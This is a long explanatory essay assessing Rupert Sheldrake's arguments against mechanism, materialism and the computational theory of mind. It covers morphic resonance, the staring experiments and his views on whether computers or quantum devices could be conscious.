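# Rupert Sheldrake's critique of mechanistic materialism and the computational theory of mind

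## What is The Science Delusion, and what does it argue against?

In his book *The Science Delusion* (2012), published in the United States as *Science Set Free*, the English biologist Rupert Sheldrake argues that ten assumptions of science have hardened into dogmas and should be treated as open questions. The title is a riposte to *The God Delusion*, the biologist Richard Dawkins's case against religion, and the publisher of the 2020 edition markets Sheldrake's book as one. The delusion, for Sheldrake, is the belief that science already understands reality in principle and has only the details left to fill in. He objects to materialism, a philosophy he thinks scientists absorb along with the findings of science and seldom examine. He does not object to the findings themselves or to the technology based on them.

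Sheldrake came to this critique from laboratory work on plants. He was a fellow of Clare College, Cambridge, from 1967 to 1973, according to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Rupert Sheldrake*. In those years he and Philip Rubery studied auxin, a hormone that travels from a plant's shoots towards its roots. They gave radioactively labelled auxin to cultured plant cells and found that uptake varied with acidity and levelled off as the concentration rose, which suggested that carrier proteins in the cell membrane were involved. According to a 2018 review, *Advances in Understanding the Mechanism of Action of the Auxin Permease AUX1*, the pair uncovered most of what plant scientists now understand about this uptake mechanism.

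None of this explained to Sheldrake's satisfaction why a plant takes the shape it does. He told the journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Scientific Heretic Rupert Sheldrake on Morphic Fields, Psychic Dogs and Other Mysteries*, that his own answer came to him suddenly in 1973. He called it morphic resonance, a proposed influence of past systems on later similar ones, and published it in 1981 in *A New Science of Life*. Mainstream scientists have rejected the hypothesis ever since, beginning with a hostile editorial in *Nature* that year. Sheldrake later turned to parapsychology, with experiments on telepathy, on dogs that seem to anticipate their owners' return and on the feeling of being stared at from behind. *The Science Delusion* brings all of this together.

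### Ten assumptions, ten questions

The method of the book is simple. Sheldrake takes a belief that he thinks most scientists hold without argument, puts a question mark after it and gives the question a chapter. Each chapter closes with sceptical questions for the reader and a summary, as the reviewer for Times Higher Education noted. In the order of the chapters, which Sheldrake (2012), in *The Science Delusion*, follows with two more on objectivity and the future of the sciences, the ten beliefs are:

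1. Nature is mechanical, and animals and people are complicated machines.
2. The total amount of matter and energy never changes, the Big Bang excepted.
3. The laws of nature are fixed for all time.
4. Matter has no consciousness, and even human consciousness is an illusion that brains produce.
5. Nature has no purpose and evolution no direction.
6. Living things inherit only through matter, above all through DNA.
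7. Memories are physical traces in the brain and vanish at death.
8. Minds sit inside heads and are nothing but the activity of brains.
9. Telepathy and other unexplained phenomena are illusions.
10. Mechanistic medicine is the only kind that really works.

These claims are of different kinds. Conservation of energy is a law that physicists test by measurement, the absence of purpose in nature is a philosophical position, and the last item is a judgment about medical treatments. Someone could reject any one of them and keep the rest. Sheldrake nonetheless presents them as a single creed in a short IAI News article, also called *The Science Delusion*, and says that scientists pick it up by "a kind of intellectual osmosis". Many scientists would answer that their work commits them only to looking for natural causes, a working rule that leaves open what else might exist.

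Two of the chapters bear directly on minds and machines. In Chapter 1 of *Science Set Free*, "Is Nature Mechanical?", Sheldrake (2012) writes that organisms form and maintain themselves and have their own goals, whereas machines have no goals and are designed and assembled from outside. In Chapter 8, "Are Minds Confined to Brains?", he disputes the belief that when someone looks at a tree in the garden, the image of the tree is in the brain. He thinks the image is in the garden, where it seems to be.

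Chapter 4, on whether matter is unconscious, links the two. Sheldrake (2013) explains the reasoning in an article on the same theme, *Setting Science Free from Materialism*. The founders of mechanistic science in the seventeenth century treated matter as unconscious machinery and added an immaterial soul to account for the human mind. Later materialists rejected the soul but still treated matter as unconscious, so their account had no place for consciousness, meaning simply having experiences. Sheldrake's solution is panpsychism, the view that some form of mind or experience is present throughout nature. He adds that if a mind is more than brain activity, it need not be confined to the head.

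That last step makes it possible that the mind extends beyond the skull but doesn't show that it does. A panpsychist can believe that each person's mind stops at the skull, and most of the philosophical argument in chapter 4 would still hold if it did. Chapter 8 therefore needs evidence of its own, which is why the book relies so heavily on the experiments on staring and telepathy.

### Materialism, mechanism and computation

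Sheldrake's opponents tend to hold several distinct views together. Materialism is the view that everything real, including minds, is physical. Some philosophers prefer the word "physicalism", because physics deals with energy and fields as well as matter, but Sheldrake uses "materialism" for both. Mechanism is the view that living things work like machines, so their parts and the laws of physics and chemistry fully explain them. The computational theory of mind is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitable program could have a mind no matter what it runs on.

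Supporters of the computational theory mean it literally. A computation is, roughly, a routine step-by-step procedure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that the same abstract procedure could run on silicon chips, neurons or pulleys and levers. The theory has several versions. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes a classical one, in which thinking combines symbols by rules much as a language combines words, and a connectionist one, in which a network of simple units changes its connections as it learns. He calls the theory the main paradigm in cognitive science and lists consciousness among the things critics say it cannot explain.

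If engineers copied every operation of a person's brain into a program, ran it on chips inside a robot, and dropped a hammer on the robot's foot, would the robot feel pain?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is a materialist, and a leading one according to Gardels (2026) in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. But in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) disputes the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. A materialist of this kind can say that pain is wholly physical, deny that the brain is a computer, and expect the robot to feel nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers is not a materialist, because he holds that experience is a real but nonphysical feature of nature. Yet he defends the principle, set out in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, that any system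 with the same functional organisation as a conscious one has the same experiences. Clifford Greenblatt points out in an abstract on The Secular Web (2014) that this principle allows for fully conscious digital computers. On Chalmers's view, the robot should be in pain.

It is also possible to accept mechanism without materialism. Sheldrake's own history includes the example of the philosopher René Descartes, who thought that animals and human bodies were machines but that the human mind was immaterial. Sheldrake describes materialism as a later step that came to dominate science only in the second half of the nineteenth century.

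He is much less careful about computers. The first belief in his list is that people are machines, "lumbering robots" in Dawkins's phrase, with brains "like genetically programmed computers". In an interview with The Sun Magazine he said that science in theory portrays humans as "just machines, computers". The 2013 article lists the treatment of the brain as a computer among recent forms of materialism. Throughout, Sheldrake treats the computer picture as the latest version of the machine picture, and he seems to assume that any argument that refutes one also refutes the other.

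Even if chapter 4 proved materialism false, that would not refute Chalmers's position or rule out a conscious computer. Sheldrake's objection to brains with software written by the genes also does not apply to most classical computationalists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do not usually claim that the mind is a programmable general-purpose computer. An argument against the computational theory has to show that the right computation could run without there being a mind.

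### Promissory materialism

Sheldrake's general criticism of materialists is that they have been promising for more than two hundred years that physics and chemistry will one day explain everything, including life and mind. He calls this "promissory materialism", a term he takes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, and cites Popper's 1977 book with John Eccles, *The Self and Its Brain*. A promissory note is a written promise to pay later. Popper's point was that materialists offer discoveries nobody has yet made as grounds for believing in materialism today.

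The book's illustration comes from 1963, when Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner invited Sheldrake, then a biochemistry student at Cambridge, and a few of his classmates to private meetings in Brenner's rooms in King's College. Crick and Brenner had recently helped to crack the genetic code. They told the students that the two big problems left in biology were development, meaning how an organism grows into its form, and consciousness. They said these remained unsolved because the people working on them were not molecular biologists, nor very bright. Crick and Brenner expected to have the answers within ten years, or maybe twenty. Brenner would work on development and Crick on consciousness, and they asked the students to join them.

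Brenner won a Nobel Prize in 2002 for studying how a tiny worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, grows from an egg. Crick was still correcting a paper on the brain the day before he died in 2004. Sheldrake says that "Crick and Brenner failed" and that the two problems remain unsolved despite dozens of sequenced genomes and ever more precise brain scans.

Sheldrake is recalling, half a century later, what a confident Crick and Brenner said in a college room. There is no particular reason to disbelieve him. The story shows that they misjudged how long their work would take, but it is weak evidence about whether minds are physical. "Failed" is also too harsh a word for Brenner, whose worm research taught biologists a good deal about development. Sheldrake's test is whether anyone has proved that physics and chemistry alone explain life and minds, but a research programme can be far from that proof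 and still be taking the right approach.

Sheldrake's charge is fair against anyone who says that science has already shown consciousness to be brain activity, because it has not yet done so. Crick did not make that claim. He called his view an "astonishing hypothesis", and Sheldrake quotes him admitting that the facts might come to support some third alternative to both the crude materialism of many neuroscientists and the religious view. Sheldrake's own theory of morphic resonance also depends on evidence still to come. When Horgan asked whether he ever doubted it, he replied that he would like to see a lot more evidence for it.

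### Morphic fields and morphic resonance

Since the 1920s, some developmental biologists have used the term "morphogenetic fields" for invisible patterns that shape a growing embryo, somewhat like a mould. In an interview, Buddha at the Gas Pump's *Rupert Sheldrake Transcript*, Sheldrake proposes similar fields for behaviour, mental activity and social groups such as flocks of birds, and calls the whole family morphic fields. These would shape the form and behaviour of self-organising systems, meaning wholes that form and maintain themselves. Such systems include molecules, crystals, cells and animals, but not tables, chairs or machines, because people assemble those.

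According to Closer to Truth's *Sheldrake's Morphic Fields*, a summary that Sheldrake approved in December 2025, a field of this sort works by probabilities, drawing the system towards a characteristic form without dictating every detail.

The new part of the proposal is its account of where the fields come from. Sheldrake thinks that genes cannot carry them and that they pass from earlier systems to later ones by morphic resonance, in which past systems influence similar later ones, more strongly the closer the likeness. A growing giraffe "tunes in", as he puts it, to millions of earlier giraffes and adds to the pool itself. Unlike the contents of a book or a hard drive, the resulting collective memory is not stored in a place, because resonance is supposed to act directly across time. Personal memory is a special case. Nothing resembles a person as closely as that person's own past, so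 resonance with it is the most specific and effective. On this account, the laws of nature are more like habits, which grow stronger with repetition.

Two predictions could show the hypothesis to be wrong. When chemists first crystallise a new compound, there are no earlier crystals of that kind and so no habit to follow. As they repeat the process, the compound should become easier to crystallise all over the world. Similarly, if experimenters in London train rats to do a new trick, rats of the same breed elsewhere should learn it faster, even though they have never met the London rats and are not descended from them. Conventional biology gives no reason to expect this. Sheldrake says it already happens, citing old rat-learning experiments that his critics interpret differently. He expects the same of people, so IQ tests should get easier as millions take them. However, the definition gives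 no scale for similarity, and it predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, so a small or inconsistent result is hard to count as evidence against the hypothesis.

Sheldrake relies heavily on the hypothesis in the book. In chapter 1 he replaces the machine's parts and plans with fields, and in chapter 7 he replaces memory traces with resonance. In chapter 8 he proposes that the fields of mental activity extend beyond the head through attention and intention. He also suggests that the field of a family or a pack stretches when its members separate and keeps them in touch at a distance, which is how he would explain telepathy.

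## Why does Sheldrake deny that nature is mechanical and that minds are confined to brains?

Sheldrake thinks the contrast between a car and a dog shows that the machine is the wrong model for life. A car has no goals of its own, and people design it, put it together in a factory and drive it where they want to go. A dog grows from a fertilised egg without anyone assembling it, and it looks for food and company of its own accord.

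The contrast between organisms and machines is real, but it concerns where organisms come from and whose purposes they serve, while mechanism is a claim about how they work. Biologists use the word "machine" loosely. When they call the heart a pump, they mean that its parts, obeying physics and chemistry, account for what it does, not that anybody built it. Self-organisation doesn't settle the matter either. A snowflake forms itself, and physicists explain its shape by the way water molecules bond. Sheldrake would say that crystals need morphic resonance too, but that is the point in dispute. A mechanist can also agree that a dog wants its dinner, and add that natural selection favoured animals whose brains produce desires.

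So the argument needs a second step, which is that the parts and the physics fail to explain how an organism gets its form.

### The genome and the case of port

In *What can DNA tell us?*, a New Scientist article, Sheldrake (2009) argues that nobody can do the calculations needed to predict folded proteins, and then cells, from genes. Genes specify the order of the amino acids in a protein, which then folds into a complicated shape. Ribonuclease, a small enzyme, could take up more than 10<sup>40</sup> shapes. Trying them at random would take billions of years, yet the enzyme folds in two minutes. Predicting a cell from the interactions of millions of proteins and other molecules would be far harder, because there are more possible arrangements than atoms in the universe. Sheldrake concludes that genes enable organisms to make proteins but contain no program or blueprint for the body. He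 adds that the human genome has only 20,000 to 25,000 genes, compared with the 100,000 biologists had expected and the roughly 38,000 in rice.

The ribonuclease calculation rules out random search, but biochemists don't think proteins fold that way. Attractions and repulsions along the chain steer it towards a stable shape, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley without trying every route. Sheldrake's claim about prediction also looks weaker now. Since 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of a great many proteins from their sequences, often about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. AlphaFold learned from known structures rather than calculating from first principles, so Sheldrake could say his exact wording still holds. But ordinary science has largely overcome the obstacle he put first in 2009. The gene count is even weaker evidence, because cells use the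 same genes in different combinations, and the number of genes is a poor guide to how complex the result can be.

Predicting a whole organism is much harder, and Sheldrake made a bet on it with Lewis Wolpert, a developmental biologist known for the idea that a cell's position in the embryo determines how it behaves, for example which genes it switches on. Both men accepted that fields of some kind shape embryos. Wolpert thought standard chemistry and physics would explain the fields, while Sheldrake thinks they involve new scientific principles.

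Sheldrake and Lewis Wolpert debated the nature of life at the 2009 Cambridge University Science Festival and agreed on a wager, recorded in Edge's *What can DNA tell us?* (2009). Wolpert bet that by 1 May 2029 scientists would work out "all the details" of at least one animal or plant, including any abnormalities, from the genome of the egg it grew from. Sheldrake bet against him. The stake is a case of Quinta do Vesuvio 2005 port, which is ageing in The Wine Society's cellars, and the Royal Society will adjudicate if the outcome isn't obvious. Wolpert died on 28 January 2021, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Lewis Wolpert CBE FMedSci FRS*, but under its terms the bet stays open until the deadline.

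Sheldrake has the better side of this bet, but winning it would prove less than he might like, because "all the details" is a very high standard. Small accidents during growth make even genetically identical animals differ, and the egg supplies the embryo with much besides its genome. A convinced mechanist could therefore have taken Sheldrake's side. A win for Wolpert would damage Sheldrake's position far more than a loss would damage mechanism, because Sheldrake says that genes cannot carry the form of the body at all.

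The general reply to Sheldrake is that a mechanistic explanation can be incomplete without having failed. He calls this promissory materialism, and the charge would be fair if mechanists offered only promises. They can't derive an animal from its genome, but they keep explaining parts of the process, including protein folding, which Sheldrake himself chose as a test. His fields have yet to produce a comparable prediction of how a particular organism will look.

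### Where is the tree?

Sheldrake holds that when we look at a tree in a garden, our image of it is out in the garden, where the tree appears to be. He proposes that light moves into the eyes and images move out, so what we see around us is in our minds but not in our brains. The mind would then in some sense touch whatever a person looks at, including the stars. Sheldrake calls this the extended mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers use the same phrase for a different idea, that a notebook or other tool can do part of a person's thinking.

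One difficulty for Sheldrake's view is that things often appear where they are not. A tree in a mirror seems to stand behind the glass, where there may be only a wall. The light from a distant star left it long ago, and the star may since have moved or exploded. Sheldrake would have to say that the mind projects an image behind the mirror, or to a place the star has left. He also doesn't need an image in the garden to account for the experience. Many philosophers think that people simply see the tree, and that there is no second, mental tree to locate.

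At the 2023 Holberg Debate in Bergen, Norway, Sheldrake joined the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann and the neuroscientist Anil Seth to discuss whether consciousness exists outside brains. Seth's theory of perception, set out in *Being You* (2021), explains the tree's apparent position without any projection. The brain receives only signals from the senses and has to work out what caused them. Experience is the brain's best guess, which Seth calls a "controlled hallucination". The guess about a tree includes its distance, so the tree looks far away, just as a map drawn in London can show the position of Paris.

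This doesn't explain why the guess comes with any experience. Sheldrake can fairly object to that, but projection doesn't explain it either, because an image in the garden needs a conscious viewer just as much as an image in the head does.

### Is memory in the brain?

Sheldrake argues similarly about memory. He claims that neuroscientists have repeatedly failed to find physical traces of memories, and that memories can survive serious brain damage. He says both would make sense if the brain tuned in to its own past by morphic resonance instead of storing memories.

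Sheldrake argued in The Guardian in 1988 against the idea that memories are stored in the brain, and the neurobiologist Steven Rose answered him there. Rose, of the Open University, studied how learning changes the nerve cells of young chicks, and he thought the evidence for storage in the brain was massive. *Fighting for Closure* (Hlavac, 2022), a Vienna master's thesis on their dispute, follows the exchange over four columns. Sheldrake objected that whenever a memory outlasted the destruction of its supposed trace, Rose could always say there was a back-up trace somewhere else. He considered storage a questionable hypothesis and complained that Rose treated it as an unquestionable truth. Rose replied that the evidence could not be read as showing that memories are not in the brain.

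Sheldrake had a point about back-up traces, since a theory that can always propose another storage site is hard to refute. But his own theory is hard to refute for the same reason. If an injury destroys a memory, he can say that the injury damaged the tuner.

Since 2012, neuroscientists have had evidence that they can produce a particular memory by acting on particular cells, which is harder for Sheldrake to accommodate. They marked the cells that were active while a mouse learned to fear one cage, then switched those cells on with light in a different cage and saw the mouse freeze. Sheldrake could say that the light retuned the mouse to its past, but that only redescribes the finding unless he can name a result that tuning predicts and storage does not.

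### The staring experiments

If vision reaches out and touches its object, perhaps people can feel it when someone looks at them from behind. Most people say they have felt this. Marks (2003), in *Ability to detect unseen staring*, recalls the psychologist Edward Titchener's explanation from 1898. An uneasy person turns round, the movement catches the eye of somebody behind, and their eyes meet. The first person then concludes that the stare came before the turn. Blackmore (2005), in *Confusion worse confounded*, accuses Sheldrake of confusing the feeling of being stared at, which ordinary sight and hearing can produce, with a supposed sense that works without them. Only an experiment that shuts out the ordinary cues can separate the two.

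In the simplest of Sheldrake's experiments, one person sits behind another and, in a random sequence of trials, either stares at the other's back or looks away. After a signal in each trial, the person in front guesses whether they are being stared at. Chance alone should make 50 per cent of the guesses correct, but Sheldrake reported 53.1 per cent. The extra correct guesses came in the staring trials, while in the others people did no better than chance. He interprets this pattern as evidence of a sense that detects stares, which would have nothing to detect when no one is staring.

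Three extra correct answers in a hundred is a small effect, and whether luck can explain it depends on the number of trials. Over 100 guesses, chance often produces a score several points away from 50%, so 53.1% would not be evidence of an effect. Over 10,000 guesses, the score by chance alone stays within about one point of 50% nineteen times out of twenty. Sheldrake relies on many thousands of trials, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The dispute is about small flaws in the experiments that could push the scores in the same direction.

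Marks and Colwell (2000), in *The psychic staring effect*, thought they had found an explanation for the results in the 24 supposedly random sequences Sheldrake had supplied to volunteers. The sequences had too few long runs and too many alternations. People who try to guess at random also alternate too often, because they expect a change after two or three identical results. If they learn after each trial whether they were right, they can pick up the sequences' pattern without noticing.

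A modest bias toward switching could produce an effect of the size Sheldrake reported, without any psychic sense. Suppose a sequence switches between staring and looking away on five trials out of eight, and a guesser who knows the last answer also switches five times out of eight. Both will switch in 25 cases out of 64 and both will repeat in 9, so the guesser will be right in 34 out of 64, or 53.1 per cent. Five in eight is an illustrative figure, not a measurement of Sheldrake's sequences.

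John Colwell and his colleagues tested whether people can detect staring in two laboratory experiments, which Marks describes. In the first, they used Sheldrake's sequences. Participants who received no feedback could not detect staring, but those who received feedback began to score above chance. In the second, the team used ten sequences from random number tables and found no evidence that participants could detect staring.

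Sheldrake replied, in a piece carried by The Daily Grail, that thousands of trials with other methods of randomisation, including coin-tossing, had already refuted Marks and Colwell's explanation, because they also gave positive and highly significant results. A fair coin has no pattern to learn, so their explanation cannot account for his whole record. But coin-tossing doesn't remove other sources of error. When both people are in one room, the person in front may hear a chair creak or a change in breathing. If the person staring also writes down the guesses, a few slips in the hoped-for direction would be enough to produce such results.

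Putting the two people in separate rooms removes most of these problems. Richard Wiseman, a psychologist and sceptic, had tried this and found nothing, while Marilyn Schlitz, a parapsychologist, had obtained positive results. In 1995 they ran the experiment together, in Wiseman's laboratory and with the same equipment. Each of them tested 16 people, as they report in *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring*. The volunteer sat about 20 metres away, in view of a video camera, while the experimenter either watched the screen or looked away for 30 seconds at a time. Electrodes on the volunteer's fingers recorded skin changes that accompany arousal, so nobody had to guess whether they were being watched.

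Wiseman's volunteers showed no effect. Schlitz's showed more arousal during the staring periods (p = 0.04), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4 times in 100. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.17), so the experiment does not show that the choice of experimenter mattered, though supporters could say that Schlitz was better at drawing out the ability. With two tests, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one will fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck.

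Summaries of the whole literature disagree. The Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia says that most experiments since the late 1980s have given positive and significant results. The Skeptic's Dictionary says that the results are negative when experimenters use a truly random process and other strict controls. If the second claim is right, it matters more than the first, because an effect that disappears as controls improve is probably an error. Sheldrake denies that the results follow this pattern.

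Sheldrake has continued to study the sense of being stared at, or "scopaesthesia". *Directional Scopaesthesia and Its Implications for Theories of Vision* (Sheldrake and Smart, 2023) examines whether people can sense the direction a stare comes from. In October 2025, Sheldrake was inviting the public to test themselves with an app called Eyesense (Sheldrake, 2025). An app could collect a lot of data cheaply, but more trials will not help if the sequences are predictable or if people can pick up ordinary cues.

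### The day-old chicks

Sheldrake had also tried working with a critic. In 1990 he and Rose planned a test of morphic resonance in Rose's laboratory, using day-old chicks, which Rose knew well and which peck at small bright objects. The experimenters let some chicks peck at a small light, then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them feel sick, so they learned to avoid the light. Control chicks pecked at a chrome bead and had a harmless injection.

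The important measurement came from later batches of chicks, which had never encountered the light or the earlier birds. If morphic resonance exists, the earlier chicks' bad experience should make each new batch a little slower to peck at the light. Sheldrake predicted that this would happen, Rose predicted that it wouldn't, and both wrote down their predictions in advance. Rose's assistant Amanda Harrison tested the chicks without knowing the hypothesis.

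The arrangement was fair, but it didn't settle the dispute. Sheldrake and Rose argued over the data for eighteen months and gave up on the joint paper they had promised. In 1992 the Italian journal *Rivista di Biologia* published Sheldrake's report, a response in which Rose called the hypothesis "disconfirmed", and a rejoinder from Sheldrake titled "Rose refuted".

Rose and Sheldrake had agreed on the experiment but not on every detail of the analysis. According to Hlavac, Rose argued that the trends in the pecking times ran against Sheldrake's prediction and that Sheldrake had ignored the first days of data. Sheldrake answered that the right measure was whether the gap between the times for the light and the bead grew, not the time taken to peck at the light alone. He admitted that he should have worded his prediction more carefully. They sent Sheldrake's analysis to Patrick Bateson, a Cambridge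 authority on learning in chicks, who found it misleading. Sheldrake said that Bateson had misunderstood what the experiment was testing.

Comparing the light with the bead is sensible because Harrison grew more practised over the weeks, and a change in her handling could alter the response to both objects. But a prediction reworded after the results are in gives a hypothesis little support, even when the new wording is better. In the end Sheldrake claimed only that the results were consistent with his hypothesis. Rose's word "disconfirmed" is also strong for a single experiment with a disputed analysis, although the burden of proof was on Sheldrake, who was proposing an influence that nobody had detected before. The obvious next step was to repeat the experiment with the measure and the statistics fixed beforehand.

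### If the experiments count for nothing

A reader who discounts both the staring and the chick experiments can still agree with much of what Sheldrake says. Organisms, unlike machines, form themselves. Nobody can yet derive an animal's body from its genome, and nobody has explained why brain activity comes with experience.

Sheldrake's claims about fields would lose support without the staring effect. Nothing observable would distinguish a mind projecting an image of a tree into the garden from a tree merely looking as if it is there. He would have to rely on the old rat-learning experiments and similar evidence for morphic resonance, and on his telepathy studies for minds that act at a distance. His account of memory would rest mainly on gaps in the evidence for memory traces, which neuroscientists have been filling.

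## Why does Sheldrake doubt that computation alone yields a mind?

Suppose a neuroscientist could trace everything that happens in a person's eyes and brain when red light arrives. She would know how the person tells red from green, but not why seeing red feels like anything. David Chalmers named this the hard problem of consciousness, and Sheldrake thinks no materialist has solved it. Some materialists say the brain produces experience as a by-product, but that experience itself has no effects. Sheldrake objects that natural selection could not then have favoured it. Others, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, call experience an illusion, and Sheldrake answers that only a conscious being can have an illusion. Dennett's defenders would say the illusion is a false belief about one's own mind, and that a brain can hold a false belief without experiencing anything.

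The hard problem of consciousness is no harder for computers than for brains. Nobody can explain why signals between nerve cells come with experience, yet they do. Anyone who doubts that a computer could be conscious therefore needs a further reason that applies to silicon but not to brain tissue.

Sheldrake's own solution is panpsychism. He follows the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argued in 2006 that a consistent materialist has to be a panpsychist. On this view, experience cannot emerge from matter that has none, so even atoms must have a primitive form of it, and human consciousness differs from theirs only in degree.

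Closer To Truth's *Sheldrake's Self-Organizing Systems at All Levels of Complexity*, another summary that Sheldrake approved in December 2025, quotes him saying that consciousness is "about choosing among possibilities". Many choices are unconscious habits. A driver turns right at a familiar junction without thinking, but has to deliberate over a map in a strange town. An electron also has several possible futures, and Sheldrake suggests that it may choose among them by habit, though he doubts that anyone could find out whether such choices are real.

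### Why the Sun but not a computer?

Sheldrake, like Strawson, distinguishes self-organising systems from mere collections of matter. The atoms and crystals in a rock organise themselves, but outside forces gave the rock its shape, so the atoms may have experiences while the rock as a whole has none. Sheldrake says the same of factory-made things such as chairs and cars. Panpsychism might seem to make conscious computers more likely, because if atoms have experiences, so do the atoms in a computer chip. But under Sheldrake's distinction, those experiences would not give the computer as a whole a mind.

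The Sun is different, because it formed from a cloud of gas that collapsed under its own gravity, and it holds itself together. In a 2021 paper, "Is the Sun Conscious?", which Mind Matters' *Panpsychism* (2022) quotes at length, Sheldrake suggests that the Sun may sense events throughout the solar system through its electromagnetic field, regulate its own body through solar flares, and perhaps communicate with other stars. His simpler argument is that materialists who think consciousness emerges from patterns of electrical activity in the brain should consider that the Sun has vastly more complex patterns.

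A data centre has complex electrical activity, as the Sun does. Mind Matters, a website sceptical of claims about thinking machines, argues that people who think complexity is enough to make a computer conscious can't easily dismiss a conscious Sun. But Sheldrake can't treat complexity as evidence of consciousness in the Sun and ignore it in a computer. Materialists have a better answer to the idea of a conscious Sun. They connect consciousness with the kinds of brain activity involved in perceiving, remembering and acting, and nobody has found anything like them in the Sun.

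Sheldrake also draws on integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by Φ (phi), roughly the degree to which a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have argued that ordinary digital computers have almost no Φ, whatever program they run. A panpsychist could therefore deny that computers are conscious without relying on the fact that they are made in factories. The theory would not help settle whether the Sun is conscious, because nobody can calculate Φ for anything so large.

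Sheldrake therefore relies on self-organisation, which is less clear than it looks. It must depend on how a system behaves once it exists, so being made in a factory can't disqualify a computer. If chemists assembled a living cell molecule by molecule, it would feed and repair itself like any other cell, and Sheldrake would presumably grant it a morphic field. Neural networks are an awkward case because engineers build the chips, but an automatic procedure adjusts the billions of connection strengths during training. Sheldrake could reasonably reply that people chose the procedure and the data, and that a network doesn't keep itself in existence as a cell does. He would then need to explain why keeping oneself in existence matters for experience.

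Murphy (2026) points out that Sheldrake's discussion of panpsychism in *The Science Delusion* does not mention the combination problem, the question of how small experiences could combine into a single larger one. Philosophers often treat this as the main objection to panpsychism. Sheldrake can say that cells combine into a conscious animal because the animal is a self-organising whole, but this only identifies which things combine. Until someone explains how they combine, a panpsychist has little basis for ruling out a conscious computer.

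### Why digital computers give morphic fields nothing to work on

Sheldrake gave a more specific argument in a November 2018 interview with Rick Archer for Buddha at the Gas Pump. Asked what practical use morphic fields might have, he imagined computers that shared a global memory through morphic resonance, but he didn't think digital computers could do this. He said morphic fields work by "imposing patterns on indeterminate events", so they need events whose outcomes aren't fixed by the prior physical state, but digital computers are "highly determinate".

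Engineers take great care to design digital chips so that small electrical fluctuations don't affect the result. A chip represents each bit as a voltage. Its circuits treat anything near the low level as 0 and anything near the high level as 1, with a wide gap between the two. Electrons jostle constantly, but if a 0 drifts a little too high, the next circuit restores it to the low level. A field that nudged a few electrons would therefore make no difference to the calculation. To change the answer, it would have to push a voltage across the gap, which would be a hardware error.

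Sheldrake told Archer that a computer with morphic resonance would have to be analogue and highly indeterminate, and that quantum computing might be going in that direction. An analogue computer represents a quantity by a continuously varying voltage, so a small disturbance can affect the result. However, analogue computers can be very predictable, and armed forces once relied on them to aim guns. Quantum computers give undetermined results when someone measures them, but their designers try to correct errors and make the right answer overwhelmingly likely.

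Digital computers can also include indeterminacy without becoming analogue. Many processors have a circuit that turns physical noise into random numbers, which a program can use to choose between options. Engineers can instead attach a device that measures quantum events. Sheldrake's argument therefore applies to how people usually run digital computers, which they could easily change.

His hopes for quantum computers are also hard to reconcile with something else he told Archer, that morphic fields apply to self-organising systems and that machines are not self-organising. If so, a factory-built quantum computer has no morphic field, however indeterminate its behaviour is. Sheldrake might say that a quantum state inside the computer could organise itself even though people built the equipment around it, but he has not developed this argument.

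### From memory to consciousness

In that part of the interview, Sheldrake was talking about memory. He had connected analogue computers with consciousness seven years earlier, at a workshop in British Columbia with the Benedictine monk David Steindl-Rast. The notes to Sheldrake's *Q&A with Brother David Steindl-Rast and audience* list "analog computers as possible framework for machine consciousness", which they discussed for less than a minute. Steindl-Rast then asked whether machine consciousness was possible after all.

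Sheldrake doesn't think that deterministic computers can be conscious, but he allows that some other artefact might be. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI will Not Become Conscious* (2023) shared a podcast clip in which, according to a computer-generated summary with the same title, he argues that existing AI runs on deterministic digital computers and leaves open that consciousness might emerge in quantum ones. The clip's title is much firmer than this position.

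Morphic fields alone would not connect memory to consciousness in Sheldrake's account. He told Archer that they carry habits, which are mostly unconscious, so a computer that tuned in to earlier computers might pick up their habits without feeling anything. His definition of consciousness as choice provides the connection. Closer To Truth quotes his view that any natural system with "possibilities that are not fixed" would have some measure of consciousness. A fully determinate computer has only one possible future, so it has nothing to choose between. This argument is better than the one about memory because it does not depend on morphic fields.

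### Looking for a field in a language model

An invented example shows what an experiment on language models could look like, though Sheldrake has not proposed one. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then drawing one at random. The random numbers usually come from a formula, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same point. Suppose an experimenter replaces the formula with a quantum device, so that nothing determines the result of each draw in advance.

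After a certain sentence, the model gives the word "tea" a probability of 0.6. In 10,000 draws from that same sentence, the expected number of "tea" results is 6,000. The standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, is √(10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 49. A total of 6,050 would therefore be unremarkable, but 6,200 would be about four standard deviations too high, and a total at least that high would occur by chance only about once in 40,000 experiments. A field that raised the probability from 0.60 to 0.62 would therefore be detectable. An effect a tenth of that size would take a hundred times as many draws to detect.

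The experimenter would also have to test the quantum device on its own, since a faulty one could cause the same excess. If habits grow stronger with repetition, as morphic resonance holds, "tea" should also become more frequent as the draws accumulate, and the experimenter could check for this. A total that stayed near 6,000 would count against a field that changes the odds. It would not rule out a field that affects only which draws come out as "tea" and not how many, but Sheldrake would have to say in advance what pattern to expect.

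The Zürich physicist Andreas Schilling (2026), in *Randomness, Quantum Uncertainty, and Emergence*, proposes a more ambitious experiment but reports no results. He would train two otherwise identical neural networks, one with random numbers from a formula and one with quantum random numbers, and compare their speed or accuracy. If the quantum network did better, he would take it as evidence of an unknown principle that creates order in complex systems within the limits of quantum uncertainty. He expects the random numbers from a single run to look normal and patterns to emerge only over a longer period.

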